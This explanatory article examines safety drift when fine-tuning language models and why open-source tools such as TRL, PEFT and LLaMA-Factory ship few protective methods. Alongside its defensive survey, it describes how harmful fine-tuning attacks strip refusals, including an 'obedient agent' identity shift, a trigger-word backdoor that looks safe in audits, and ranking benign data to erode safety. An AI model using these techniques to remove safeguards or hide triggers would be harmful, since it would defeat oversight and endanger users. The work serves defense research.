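# Why safety techniques are or are not adopted in open-source fine-tuning tools

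## What are fine-tuning toolchains, and what can fine-tuning do to a model's safety?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained language model on a smaller dataset, to adapt it to a task such as answering customers' questions or summarising medical notes. People can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to copy, and train it on their own machines with open-source software, or they can upload their data to a hosted service that does the training. The released chat version of a model (the aligned model) has usually had extra training to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can weaken that refusal even when the new data are harmless. Researchers have published dozens of methods to prevent or repair this, but a method has little practical effect unless the software people use includes it. That software has layers, with different people in charge of each.

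### How fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest and commonest kind, the dataset consists of texts that the model should learn to produce, typically prompts followed by good answers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to make those texts more probable. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for one widely used implementation, gives the loss (the quantity that training drives down) as

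$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, a token being a word or a piece of one, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given all the earlier ones. When the dataset keeps prompts and answers apart, the software by default includes only the answer tokens in the loss. The loss doesn't measure behaviour outside the dataset. If no example concerns a request for malware, the loss is the same whether or not the model still refuses such requests, so training can change the parameters that produce the refusal.

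Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs less. They keep each $d \times k$ weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and add the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, where *B* is $d \times r$, *A* is $r \times k$, and *r* is small. Training changes only *A* and *B*. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. The number of trained parameters per matrix is *r*(*d* + *k*). *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical values of 4,096 for the width and 8 for the rank *r*. For a square matrix of that width, LoRA trains 65,536 parameters instead of 16,777,216, or one for every 256. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

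Deleting the added matrices $B$ and $A$ restores the original model. While they are in place, the model computes with $W_0 + BA$, so freezing $W_0$ does not guarantee that fine-tuning preserves the model's refusals.

### The layers of the toolchain

Few people write the training code themselves. They use a toolchain, a stack of libraries in which each calls on the ones below it. PyTorch, at the bottom, does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers and calculates how the loss changes with each parameter. Meta created it, and the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now oversees it. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, maintains the next three libraries. Transformers loads models and provides a general training loop, the Trainer. PEFT provides LoRA and similar methods. TRL provides ready-made trainers for supervised fine-tuning and for learning from preferences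 or rewards.

Many users work directly with tools built on top of these. Axolotl, from the company Axolotl AI, runs a whole training job from one configuration file. LLaMA-Factory, which Yaowei Zheng and other contributors maintain, adds a web page where the user can pick a model and a dataset. Unsloth, from Daniel and Michael Han's company, replaces parts of the computation with faster code. According to Hugging Face's *Unsloth Integration*, Unsloth trains models up to twice as fast with up to 80% less graphics memory.

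A default is what software does when the user sets nothing, and tools built on other software inherit its defaults unless they override them. TRL's supervised trainer wraps the Transformers Trainer and inherits all its attributes. Hugging Face lists four settings for which TRL substitutes its own default. The learning rate, which governs the size of each training step, is 2 × 10⁻⁵ in TRL and 5 × 10⁻⁵ in Transformers; the other three concern number format, memory saving and how often the program logs its progress. The other inherited settings keep their Transformers defaults, so a TRL user who sets nothing trains for three passes over the data.

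The same thing happens one layer up. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), Axolotl and Unsloth had built directly on TRL's trainers, so when TRL renamed an argument or changed a default, the change "became someone else's incident". TRL had three million downloads a month by then. Changes lower down, in Transformers, can also cause failures. In the forum thread *TypeError with TrainingArguments evaluation_strategy in SFTTrainer with Unsloth*, an Unsloth user posted a script that crashed because Transformers no longer accepted one of its arguments.

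Tools do not always inherit the defaults of the libraries they build on. LLaMA-Factory uses TRL for training on preferences and rewards but has its own supervised trainer, so a new default in TRL's supervised trainer would not reach its users. A tool can also override what it inherits. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* shows how to replace the loss function of the Transformers Trainer, which would also remove any safety term built into the default loss. Unsloth modifies Transformers itself while the program runs. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), who built a toolkit that can use either TRL or Unsloth, warn that identical configurations can train differently depending on which library the script imports first. A maintainer, someone who decides what code enters a library and keeps it working, could therefore reach a great many users by adding one safety default to Transformers or TRL,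 but could not be sure that it would take effect in every tool built on them.

### What happens to refusals

In fine-tuning software, "safety" can refer to the security of the user's computer or to the model's behaviour. The first is a concern because some models come with program code, and loading them can run something malicious. TRL will not load a model that ships its own Python code unless the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The second sense covers how the model responds to requests, for instance whether it helps with a fraud when someone asks. Safety drift is a change in this behaviour caused by fine-tuning, usually a fall in refusals of harmful requests.

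Qi, Zeng and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two aligned models, GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade.

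The fine-tuning runs used three kinds of training data. Some used 10 to 100 openly harmful requests with compliant answers. Others used 10 innocuous-looking conversations in which the model adopts the identity of an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and carries out harmless instructions. The rest used Alpaca and Dolly, popular public datasets of ordinary, harmless instructions.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
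|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation), which Qi and colleagues used both before and after training. The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five training steps on Llama-2.

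Fine-tuning on harmless data reduced safety much less than fine-tuning on harmful data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2 still did not give a fully harmful answer to roughly five in six of the test instructions. In every run with harmless data, safety fell more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether an answer contains prohibited content, not how much harm it could do in practice.

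The researchers suggest two possible causes for the harmless case. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. In the harmful case, the models also answered kinds of requests that were not included in the ten examples. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, says this suggests that fine-tuning removes safeguards on abilities the model already had rather than teaching it new ones.

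Ordinary training settings also made a difference. The harmless runs on Llama-2 followed Meta's official recipe, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128 examples. When Qi and colleagues raised the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and cut the batch size to between 16 and 64, the harmfulness rate generally rose. TRL uses the lower of these learning rates by default and Transformers the higher, and both default to batches of only eight examples per processor. Existing defaults may therefore already affect how much safety a user loses, whatever the maintainers' reasons for choosing them. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one small model with all its parameters in training, and Hugging Face advises a higher rate for LoRA, about 10⁻⁴.

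### Which harmless examples do the damage

Some of the thousands of examples in Alpaca and Dolly damage a model's safety far more than others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, developed a way to rank them. They trained a model on harmful data and recorded how its parameters moved, which gave them a "danger direction". They found a "safety direction" in the same way, by training on people's preferences for safe answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how its parameters moved along both directions.

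The model's parameters moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. During most of this movement, its score on an automatic safety measure fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped below 1. Llama-2 followed a similar pattern, but Llama 3.1 trained on Alpaca declined more evenly. When the drop is delayed, a safety test early in training could give a reassuring result shortly before the score collapses.

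Wang and colleagues score a training example by computing the parameter change that one training step on it would cause, and measuring how much further that change points towards danger than towards safety. They ranked the examples in each dataset by this score, drew five sets of 1,000 examples from each ranking, from top to bottom, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each set. Qwen3-8B answered 71.3% of harmful test requests after training on the riskiest set from Dolly, and 2.6% after training on the safest. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 79.8% and 4.7%.

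These percentages overstate what a typical user would see, because the experiment used ten passes over the data and a learning rate that Wang and colleagues chose to cause stronger degradation. The contrast between the sets is more useful, and it largely held when they scored the examples on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and then trained the 32-billion-parameter one (28.9% versus 2.0%). The contrast weakened across model families. Even the safest set, as scored on Qwen, left Llama answering 28% of harmful requests.

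A ready-made model that simply rates how safe each example looks can also identify the riskiest and safest sets. It separated them by 43.8 percentage points on average, compared with 49.9 for the new method, but was much worse at ordering the sets in between.

All these runs used LoRA through LLaMA-Factory, so the drift appeared in the kind of set-up that ordinary users have.

### The careless user and the attacker

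Qi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people who might end up with an unsafe model. The first is a well-meaning developer who, for example, turns an aligned model into a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original safety training and does not notice that it has worn off. The second is an attacker who picks training data to remove the model's refusals.

A safety default that users can switch off protects only careless users, who leave it on. An attacker with an open-weight model has the weights and the training tool's source code, and can change a setting, delete a line of code or install an older version. A hosted service has more control because the provider runs the training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues proposed that hosted services could mix mandatory safety examples into every customer's data, and that the open-source community could build trainers that mix them in by default.

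Control over the training does not guarantee a safe model either. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests that each ended in three nonsense words, and on 100 ordinary refusals. The model gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of the plain test instructions, so it would have looked nearly safe in an audit. With the three words added, the rate was 63.3%. An attacker could also use a ranking like that of Wang and colleagues to pick the harmless examples that most damage a model's safety, which no filter for harmful text would stop.

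The rows for Alpaca and Dolly are therefore the ones that matter for a default in an open-source library. Such a default would not stop someone with ten harmful examples, which is a reason not to rely on it against attackers, but this does not reduce its value to the school-chatbot developer.

### Five levels of adoption

A tool can partly adopt a method without making it a default. The five levels of adoption below apply to any feature of a training tool, and several of the examples are unrelated to safety.

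1. **Paper code.** The researchers publish a repository that reproduces their results, and anyone else who wants the method has to adapt it. Wang and colleagues released their risk score in this form.
2. **Documented example.** The library's manual points to working code that users can copy, but the library itself does not contain the feature. TRL's supervised trainer has no native support for diffusion language models, and its manual links to a script that extends it to one.
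3. **Built-in option.** The code is in the library and the user has to turn it on. TRL includes an alternative loss called Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which runs only if the user writes `loss_type="dft"`.
4. **Default.** The feature runs unless the user turns it off. TRL computes the loss in small chunks to save memory, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* tells readers who want this that "there is nothing to do". One setting brings back the plain version.
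5. **Enforced check.** The user cannot turn it off. OpenAI was already screening its customers' fine-tuning data in 2023, although the screening let through all 100 of Qi and colleagues' harmful examples. An open-source library can hardly enforce anything of the kind on people who run it themselves, since they can edit the code.

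## How do the main safety methods for fine-tuning work?

The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) groups safety methods for fine-tuning by when they act. Some change the model's original safety training, some change the fine-tuning, and some repair the model afterwards. The timing largely determines who can use a method. Only whoever does the safety training can change it, and only whoever runs the fine-tuning can change its data or loss function, but anyone who has the finished weights can try to repair them.

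Lack of data also limits which methods people can use. Huang and colleagues assume that the provider of a hosted service controls every stage and owns two datasets, one of harmful questions with safe answers and one of harmful questions with harmful answers. Someone who downloads Llama-2-7B-Chat gets the weights but not the data Meta used for safety training, and has to find a substitute such as BeaverTails, a public research dataset. Below, "safety data" means harmful requests paired with refusals or other safe answers.

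### Before fine-tuning

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, start from a model's hidden embeddings, the vectors that its attention layers produce. Suppose fine-tuning adds a change $\tilde W$ to a layer's weights $W$. For an input $x$, the layer's output moves from $Wx$ to $Wx + \tilde W x$. When they measured this drift on safety data, it grew with the share of harmful examples in the user's dataset, and they suspect that it is what breaks the refusals. Their method therefore trains the model to go on giving safe answers while something disturbs its embeddings. Each training step has three parts:

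1. The trainer runs a batch of safety data through the model and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's embedding $e_l$. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the embedding would raise the loss fastest.
2. For each layer it computes a disturbance in that direction:
$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}}{\lVert \nabla_{(e_1,\dots,e_L)}\mathcal{L} \rVert}$$
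The constant $\rho$ fixes the total size of the disturbance over all *L* layers.
3. It runs the same batch again with the disturbances added, and updates the weights to lower the loss of this second run.

The two runs double the time per step, but the safety training happens only once, however many people fine-tune the model later. It needs none of their data, and they can use an ordinary trainer.

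This arrangement suits a hosted service that trains its own models, but it is awkward for an open-source library, whose users mostly start from a model that someone else has already aligned. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a library that lists Vaccine among the methods that replace the fine-tuning trainer and run on the user's own dataset. The name Vaccine thus refers to two procedures with different inputs.

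A second preparatory method can start from a downloaded chat model. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The remedy is further training on "safety recovery examples", in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and turns into a refusal. The experiment used 256 of these examples to train Llama-2-7B-Chat, and half the time the example answer was a refusal from the start. To preserve the model's other behaviour, the training also included ordinary Alpaca instructions answered by the original model. The loss weighted the safety examples at 0.2 and the ordinary ones at 0.8.

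### During fine-tuning: adding safety data

The simplest method is to mix safety data into the user's dataset and train as usual. The loss then covers refusals as well as task answers, so weakening the refusals increases the loss. SafeInstr, an early version described in *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), adds about 3% safety examples. The user needs these examples but no new software. The method protects only against the kinds of requests the examples cover. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that a moderate number of examples can hardly cover every creative way of making a harmful request.

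Mixing is an old idea in continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) borrows two other, more elaborate techniques from that field. One of them, dark experience replay, stores some safety examples together with the aligned model's logits *z*, the raw scores it gave to the possible next tokens before fine-tuning. The trainer adds the penalty $\lambda \lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$ to the loss, where $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's scores and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The stored scores hold more information than the text of the refusal, because they record how likely the aligned model was to produce each alternative token.

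The other technique, averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM), uses the safety data only to correct the direction of training. At each step the trainer computes one gradient from the user's data and one from the safety data. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the task would harm safety, and the trainer removes the conflicting part:

$$g_{\text{user}} \leftarrow g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}^\top g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

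With $g_{\text{user}} = (3, -4)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (0, 1)$, the dot product is −4 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). A small enough step with this gradient leaves the loss on the stored examples roughly unchanged. Both techniques require changes to the training loop.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between the two kinds of data. The trainer takes $K_1$ steps on safety data, then $K_2$ steps on the user's data, and repeats the cycle. They wanted to keep $K_1$ small, since every safety step is extra work for the provider. With few safety steps, however, the weights travelled a long way during each stretch on the user's data, and the short return to safety data did not make up for it. Lisa therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the point where the previous stretch ended:

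$$\tilde w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \; f(w) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$
$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \; h(w) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde w_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the loss on safety data, $h$ is the loss on the user's data and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. (In Vaccine, $\rho$ is the size of the disturbance.) For example, if a model has a single weight, which was 0 at the end of its last stretch of training on safety data, and the user's loss is $(w - 10)^2/2$, training without the penalty moves the weight towards 10. With the penalty, the combined loss is lowest at 5 when $\rho = 1$ and at 2 when $\rho = 4$. In practice the trainer takes only a fixed number of steps towards each minimum. Besides the safety data, the user needs a trainer that can switch datasets and store a copy of the weights from the last switch.

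### During fine-tuning: staying close to the original model

Other methods leave the user's dataset alone and restrict how far the model can move. Alssum and colleagues adapt two general penalties of this kind. Elastic weight consolidation adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

to the loss, where $\theta^{\text{safe}}$ are the aligned model's parameters and $F_i$, the Fisher information, is large for parameters that strongly affect the loss on safety data. Someone has to compute $F$ from such data beforehand, after which the trainer no longer needs the examples. Learning without forgetting compares the models' internal states instead. For each of the user's prompts, it penalises the difference between the last hidden vector of the model in training and that of the aligned model, and so needs no safety data at all.

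Both penalties apply throughout an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposes a loss that protects mainly the opening tokens, where a model either starts to refuse or starts to comply:

$$-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ sets how tightly the loss holds the token at position *t*. Its effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for each token multiplied by

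$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

At the start of training the two models are identical and every weight is 1. A token's weight falls as training makes it more probable than it was under the aligned model. The experiments set $\beta$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token at positions two to five ten times more probable, its weight is about 0.02, so training almost stops raising its probability. For the same increase, the weight is 0.48 at the first position and 0.89 after the fifth.

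The trainer needs a new loss function and the aligned model's probabilities for the user's training texts. It doesn't need safety data or the base model's weights. With LoRA, the aligned model's frozen weights are already in memory, so the trainer can get those probabilities by switching off the added matrices.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a method that selects tokens by their identity rather than by their position. PACT first has the aligned model answer a set of harmful questions. At each position, it compares the probabilities that the aligned and base models give every token in the vocabulary, then averages the differences. In an analysis of Qwen2.5-7B, the tokens with the largest differences included "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the model's relative probabilities for these tokens near the aligned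 model's. The penalty is strongest for the tokens with the largest differences.

PACT also addresses a problem that affects any method using the aligned model as a reference. If a training example contains a harmful answer, the aligned model predicts each token after reading the harmful text before it, which can make it less likely to refuse. PACT therefore also runs the aligned model on the answer without the user's prompt and blends the two sets of predictions. This precision requires more inputs, namely the aligned model, the base model, harmful questions and a new loss.

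#### SaLoRA's fixed module

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, change the structure of LoRA instead of the loss. They begin with about 300 harmful prompts and safe responses, run them through the aligned model, and record the inputs $X_h$ that reach each layer. The layer's outputs on this material are $W X_h$. A singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for most of these outputs, and the matrix $U$ has those directions as its columns. The safety module is then

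$$C = I - UU^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. Multiplying a vector by $C$ deletes the part of it that lies along the columns of $U$. SaLoRA puts $C$ after the trained matrices, so fine-tuning changes the layer's output by $C(BA - B_0A_0)x$, where $B_0$ and $A_0$ are the starting values of $B$ and $A$. Whatever $B$ and $A$ learn, they cannot alter the output along the protected directions. $C$ stays fixed during training.

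Training becomes harder because $C$ blocks some of the gradient. Li and colleagues compensate by using a small part of the user's data to choose starting values for $B$ and $A$, so that training begins in directions that matter for the task. A user needs the 300 or so safety examples, two preliminary calculations and a modified LoRA layer, but not the base weights.

#### Averaging the weights

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, use no safety data. They keep an exponential moving average of the weights, and after each training step *t* the trainer computes

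$$\theta_{\text{EMA},t} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{EMA},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights from the latest training step, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the share given to the old average. Averaging is meant to smooth training and keep the model near its starting point, where its refusals still work. A larger $\eta$ preserves more refusals but slows learning of the task.

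The formula does not fully explain this effect. If the average starts at the original weights $\theta_0$, their share of it after *T* steps is $\eta^T$. Kim and colleagues give $\eta$ as 0.1 in their description of the set-up, but 0.25 as the best value in a comparison. At 0.25, the original weights' share falls to about one millionth after ten steps, and the most recent weights make up 75% of the average. A run of several hundred steps would therefore end almost exactly where ordinary fine-tuning does. To keep the model close to its original weights, the trainer would have to do something more, such as mixing those weights back in at every step. Kim and colleagues' conclusion suggests something of this kind, since it describes the average as acting on the original parameters. A maintainer who implemented the formula as printed might get little protection from it.

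They also tried a one-off version that leaves no such doubt. After training, they mixed the finished weights with the original ones, which made up at most half of the mix. This takes a few lines of code and a copy of the aligned model.

#### Changing the system prompt

Lyu and colleagues change only the text around the user's message. Developers often give a chat model a safety prompt, a system prompt that tells it to be helpful but to avoid harmful content. The usual advice is to format messages in the same way during fine-tuning and in use, since a mismatch can hurt performance on the task. Lyu and colleagues recommend a deliberate mismatch, which they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing":

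1. Fine-tune the model without the safety prompt.
2. Put the safety prompt before every message once the model is in use.

"Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning" recommends fine-tuning a model without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is used. The paper's explanation is that a fine-tuned model loses its refusals mainly on inputs that look like its training examples. Adding a safety prompt that was absent from those examples would make the input look different, so more of the original behaviour would survive. When Llama 2 was trained on school mathematics with the safety prompt in place, it complied with 18% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 1% when the prompt was added only after training.

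This method needs no extra data, weights or code, but whoever deploys the model has to control the prompt. A company running a chatbot normally does. Someone who publishes fine-tuned weights can recommend a safety prompt but can't make others use it.

### After fine-tuning: Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA (Hsu et al.) changes a finished LoRA update in the layers where it looks risky. The user supplies the aligned model, its base model and the update. The method treats each layer separately.

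**The subspace.** For each layer they subtract the base weights from the aligned weights:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

For Llama 2, *V* is the chat model's weights minus the base model's, both of which Meta has released. The columns of *V* span a subspace, which is the set of all directions reachable by combining them. Hsu and colleagues assume that this subspace represents safety.

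**The projection.** The matrix

$$P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

projects onto the subspace, keeping whatever lies inside it and deleting the rest. If the LoRA update is $\Delta W = BA$, its projected version is $P\,\Delta W$.

**The threshold.** Projecting every layer would remove much of what the model had learned about the task. Hsu and colleagues therefore measure how similar each update is to its projection:

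$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\, P\,\Delta W \rangle}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert \; \lVert P\,\Delta W \rVert}$$

The inner product in the numerator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. If *s* is below a threshold $\tau$, the layer gets the projected update; otherwise it keeps the original one. The user can also choose a number of layers, *K*, and project the *K* layers with the lowest similarity.

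In a two-dimensional example, the safety direction is (1, 0) and a layer's update is (3, 4). Projecting the update onto the safety direction gives (3, 0). The inner product of the update and its projection is 9, and their lengths are 5 and 3, so their similarity is 9/15 = 0.6. Safe LoRA replaces the update with (3, 0) if the threshold is 0.7 but leaves it unchanged if the threshold is 0.5. A layer with the update (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.8, so it keeps its update at either threshold.

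SaLoRA would do the opposite with the same numbers. If (1, 0) were the direction it protects, it would turn a change of (3, 4) in the layer's output into (0, 4). The two methods define a safety direction differently. In SaLoRA, it describes the aligned model's outputs on harmful prompts, which fine-tuning should leave undisturbed. In Safe LoRA, it describes how the weights changed when the base model became the aligned one, and fine-tuning should change the weights only in similar ways.

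The similarity test measures how far an update strays from the line through the safety direction, but not which way the update goes along that line. For an exact projection, *s* equals the length of the projected update divided by the length of the original, so it is never negative. The update (−3, 4) also has a similarity of 0.6, but it becomes (−3, 0), which points directly against the safety training.

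In a real layer, *V* can have thousands of columns. If *V* is square and its columns are independent, they span the whole space, so *P* is the identity matrix. Every update then has a similarity of 1, and the method changes nothing. The exact formula therefore restricts fine-tuning only where the aligned and base weights differ in too few directions to span the space.

Hsu and colleagues also offer a faster version, which avoids the slow matrix inversion:

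$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

This *C* is unrelated to SaLoRA's. Computing the faster version took 0.0086 seconds on an Nvidia H100, compared with 2.17 seconds for the exact matrix. The faster version stretches or shrinks each direction according to how strongly the aligned and base weights differ along it, so it is not a true projection. When *V* = (1, 0), both versions turn (3, 4) into (3, 0). When *V* = (0.1, 0), the exact version still gives (3, 0), but the faster one gives (0.3, 0). The faster version can therefore cancel most of the fine-tuning in a layer that alignment barely changed.

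Safe LoRA needs no data or training, and the program can keep the difference matrices on disk and load them one layer at a time. It does need a sensible threshold for choosing which layers to project. Hsu and colleagues projected about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to get a good balance between safety and performance. Li and colleagues object that the results depend on such settings, and that the method can't be used when a developer has released only the chat model.

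Another doubt is whether *V* contains only safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that an aligned model has been trained to follow instructions and match human preferences as well as to be safe. The difference from the base model mixes all three. Seth and colleagues add that researchers disagree about whether safety occupies a separable part of the weights at all.

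Task arithmetic, a simpler repair in SafeTune, multiplies the same kind of difference by a constant and adds it to the fine-tuned weights. In the two-dimensional example, a constant of 2 would change the update from (3, 4) to (5, 4). This leaves what the model learned for its task in place and relies on the added safety component to outweigh the damage.

### Unlearning, steering and filter models

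Unlearning also starts from the finished model, but trains it again. The user supplies a "forget set" of harmful material and a "retain set" of material the model should still handle well. The crudest version, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set, which makes those texts less probable. Negative preference optimization treats the harmful answers as the rejected options in a comparison, and other versions redirect the model's internal activations when it processes harmful content. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* follows a similar principle, raising the loss on harmful inputs while trying to preserve performance on the task. Seth and colleagues observe that making a forget set requires someone to be able to write the harm down. They also warn that unlearning may suppress knowledge without erasing it, since other researchers have restored unlearned hazardous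 behaviour with light fine-tuning.

Steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's activations as it generates text. The user runs contrasting prompts, for example harmful and harmless ones, through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. The difference between the two groups gives a direction associated with refusal. A small function attached to that layer then adds a multiple of this direction to the activations each time the model produces a token. Some versions intervene only when a detector finds that the request meets some condition, and others adjust the probabilities of the next token directly. The repair exists only in the program that serves the model, so anyone who copies the weights gets the unrepaired version.

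A filter is a separate program, often itself a language model, that checks requests before they reach the fine-tuned model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Fine-tuning does not change how the filter works, because the filter does not depend on the model's own refusals. It has to run alongside the model whenever the model is in use.

### What the user must supply

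*Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) criticises existing methods for placing strict requirements on the fine-tuning process. Seth and colleagues find that the usual reason for ruling out a type of method is what it requires the user to supply. The table assumes the user already has the aligned model and a dataset for the task.

| Method | When it acts | Extra data | Base weights | Change to the training software |
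|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine (original form) | Before | Safety data | As the starting point | New trainer for the safety stage |
| Safety recovery examples | Before | Harmful requests with harmful answers and refusals; ordinary instructions | No | Weighted loss in an extra training stage |
| Mixing in refusals | During | Safety data | No | None |
| Dark experience replay, A-GEM | During | Safety data | No | New training loop |
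| Lisa | During | Safety data | No | New training loop |
| Elastic weight consolidation | During | Safety data, once beforehand | No | New loss |
| Learning without forgetting | During | None | No | New loss |
| Loss that protects the first tokens | During | None | No | New loss |
| PACT | During | Harmful questions | Yes | New loss |
| SaLoRA | During | About 300 safety examples | No | New LoRA layer |
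| Weight averaging | During | None | No | Small addition to the loop |
| Safety prompt only in use | During and in use | None | No | None |
| Safe LoRA | After | None | Yes | None; one extra step after training |
| Task arithmetic | After | None | Yes | None; one extra step after training |
| Unlearning | After | Forget set and retain set | No | Second training run with a new loss |
| Steering | In use | Contrasting prompts | No | None; special code for serving the model |
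| Filter model | In use | None | No | None; a second model to run |

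## Which safety methods do open-source fine-tuning libraries ship?

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, implements methods from dozens of research papers, but its documentation describes no method designed to preserve a model's refusals. PEFT, which provides LoRA, has several options that limit forgetting, but their developers wanted to protect general knowledge, not safety. NVIDIA published a complete safety recipe for open-weight models, though it kept the recipe outside its training library and has since deprecated it.

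Code often contains undocumented features, so "none found" below means only that the documentation describes no such method. The libraries also change quickly. The download page for Hugging Face's *TRL* listed 1.19.0 as the current version in early December 2026. The trainer details below come from the manual for version 1.12.0, and the list of papers comes from the development version that followed 1.10.0, so neither would show methods added to TRL later.

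### TRL's supervised trainer

TRL's supervised trainer records eight metrics during training, and Hugging Face lists no safety measure among them. Three count steps, passes over the data and tokens processed. Two more, the learning rate and the size of the gradient, describe the updates to the model. The last three describe the model's predictions. They are the loss, the entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) and the token accuracy (how often its first choice matches the dataset). The trainer computes these three on the user's own texts, so they can all improve while the model stops refusing harmful requests.

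A user could add a rough safety check without writing new code. The trainer accepts several evaluation datasets, and one of them could contain harmful requests paired with refusals. If the loss on that dataset rose during training, the model would be getting less likely to produce those refusals. The check is rough because the loss depends on the exact wording, and a model can refuse in other words. To find out whether the model complies with harmful requests, the user would have to generate answers and grade them.

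The trainer also accepts a replacement loss function, a function that computes extra metrics, and callbacks, which are code that runs at set points during training. Without changing TRL itself, researchers could use these to attach several of the methods that need a new loss, but TRL doesn't come with any safety code to attach. The first example in the manual fine-tunes Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, on a general conversation dataset called Capybara. Someone who copies it trains with the ordinary loss and no added safety data, and runs no safety test.

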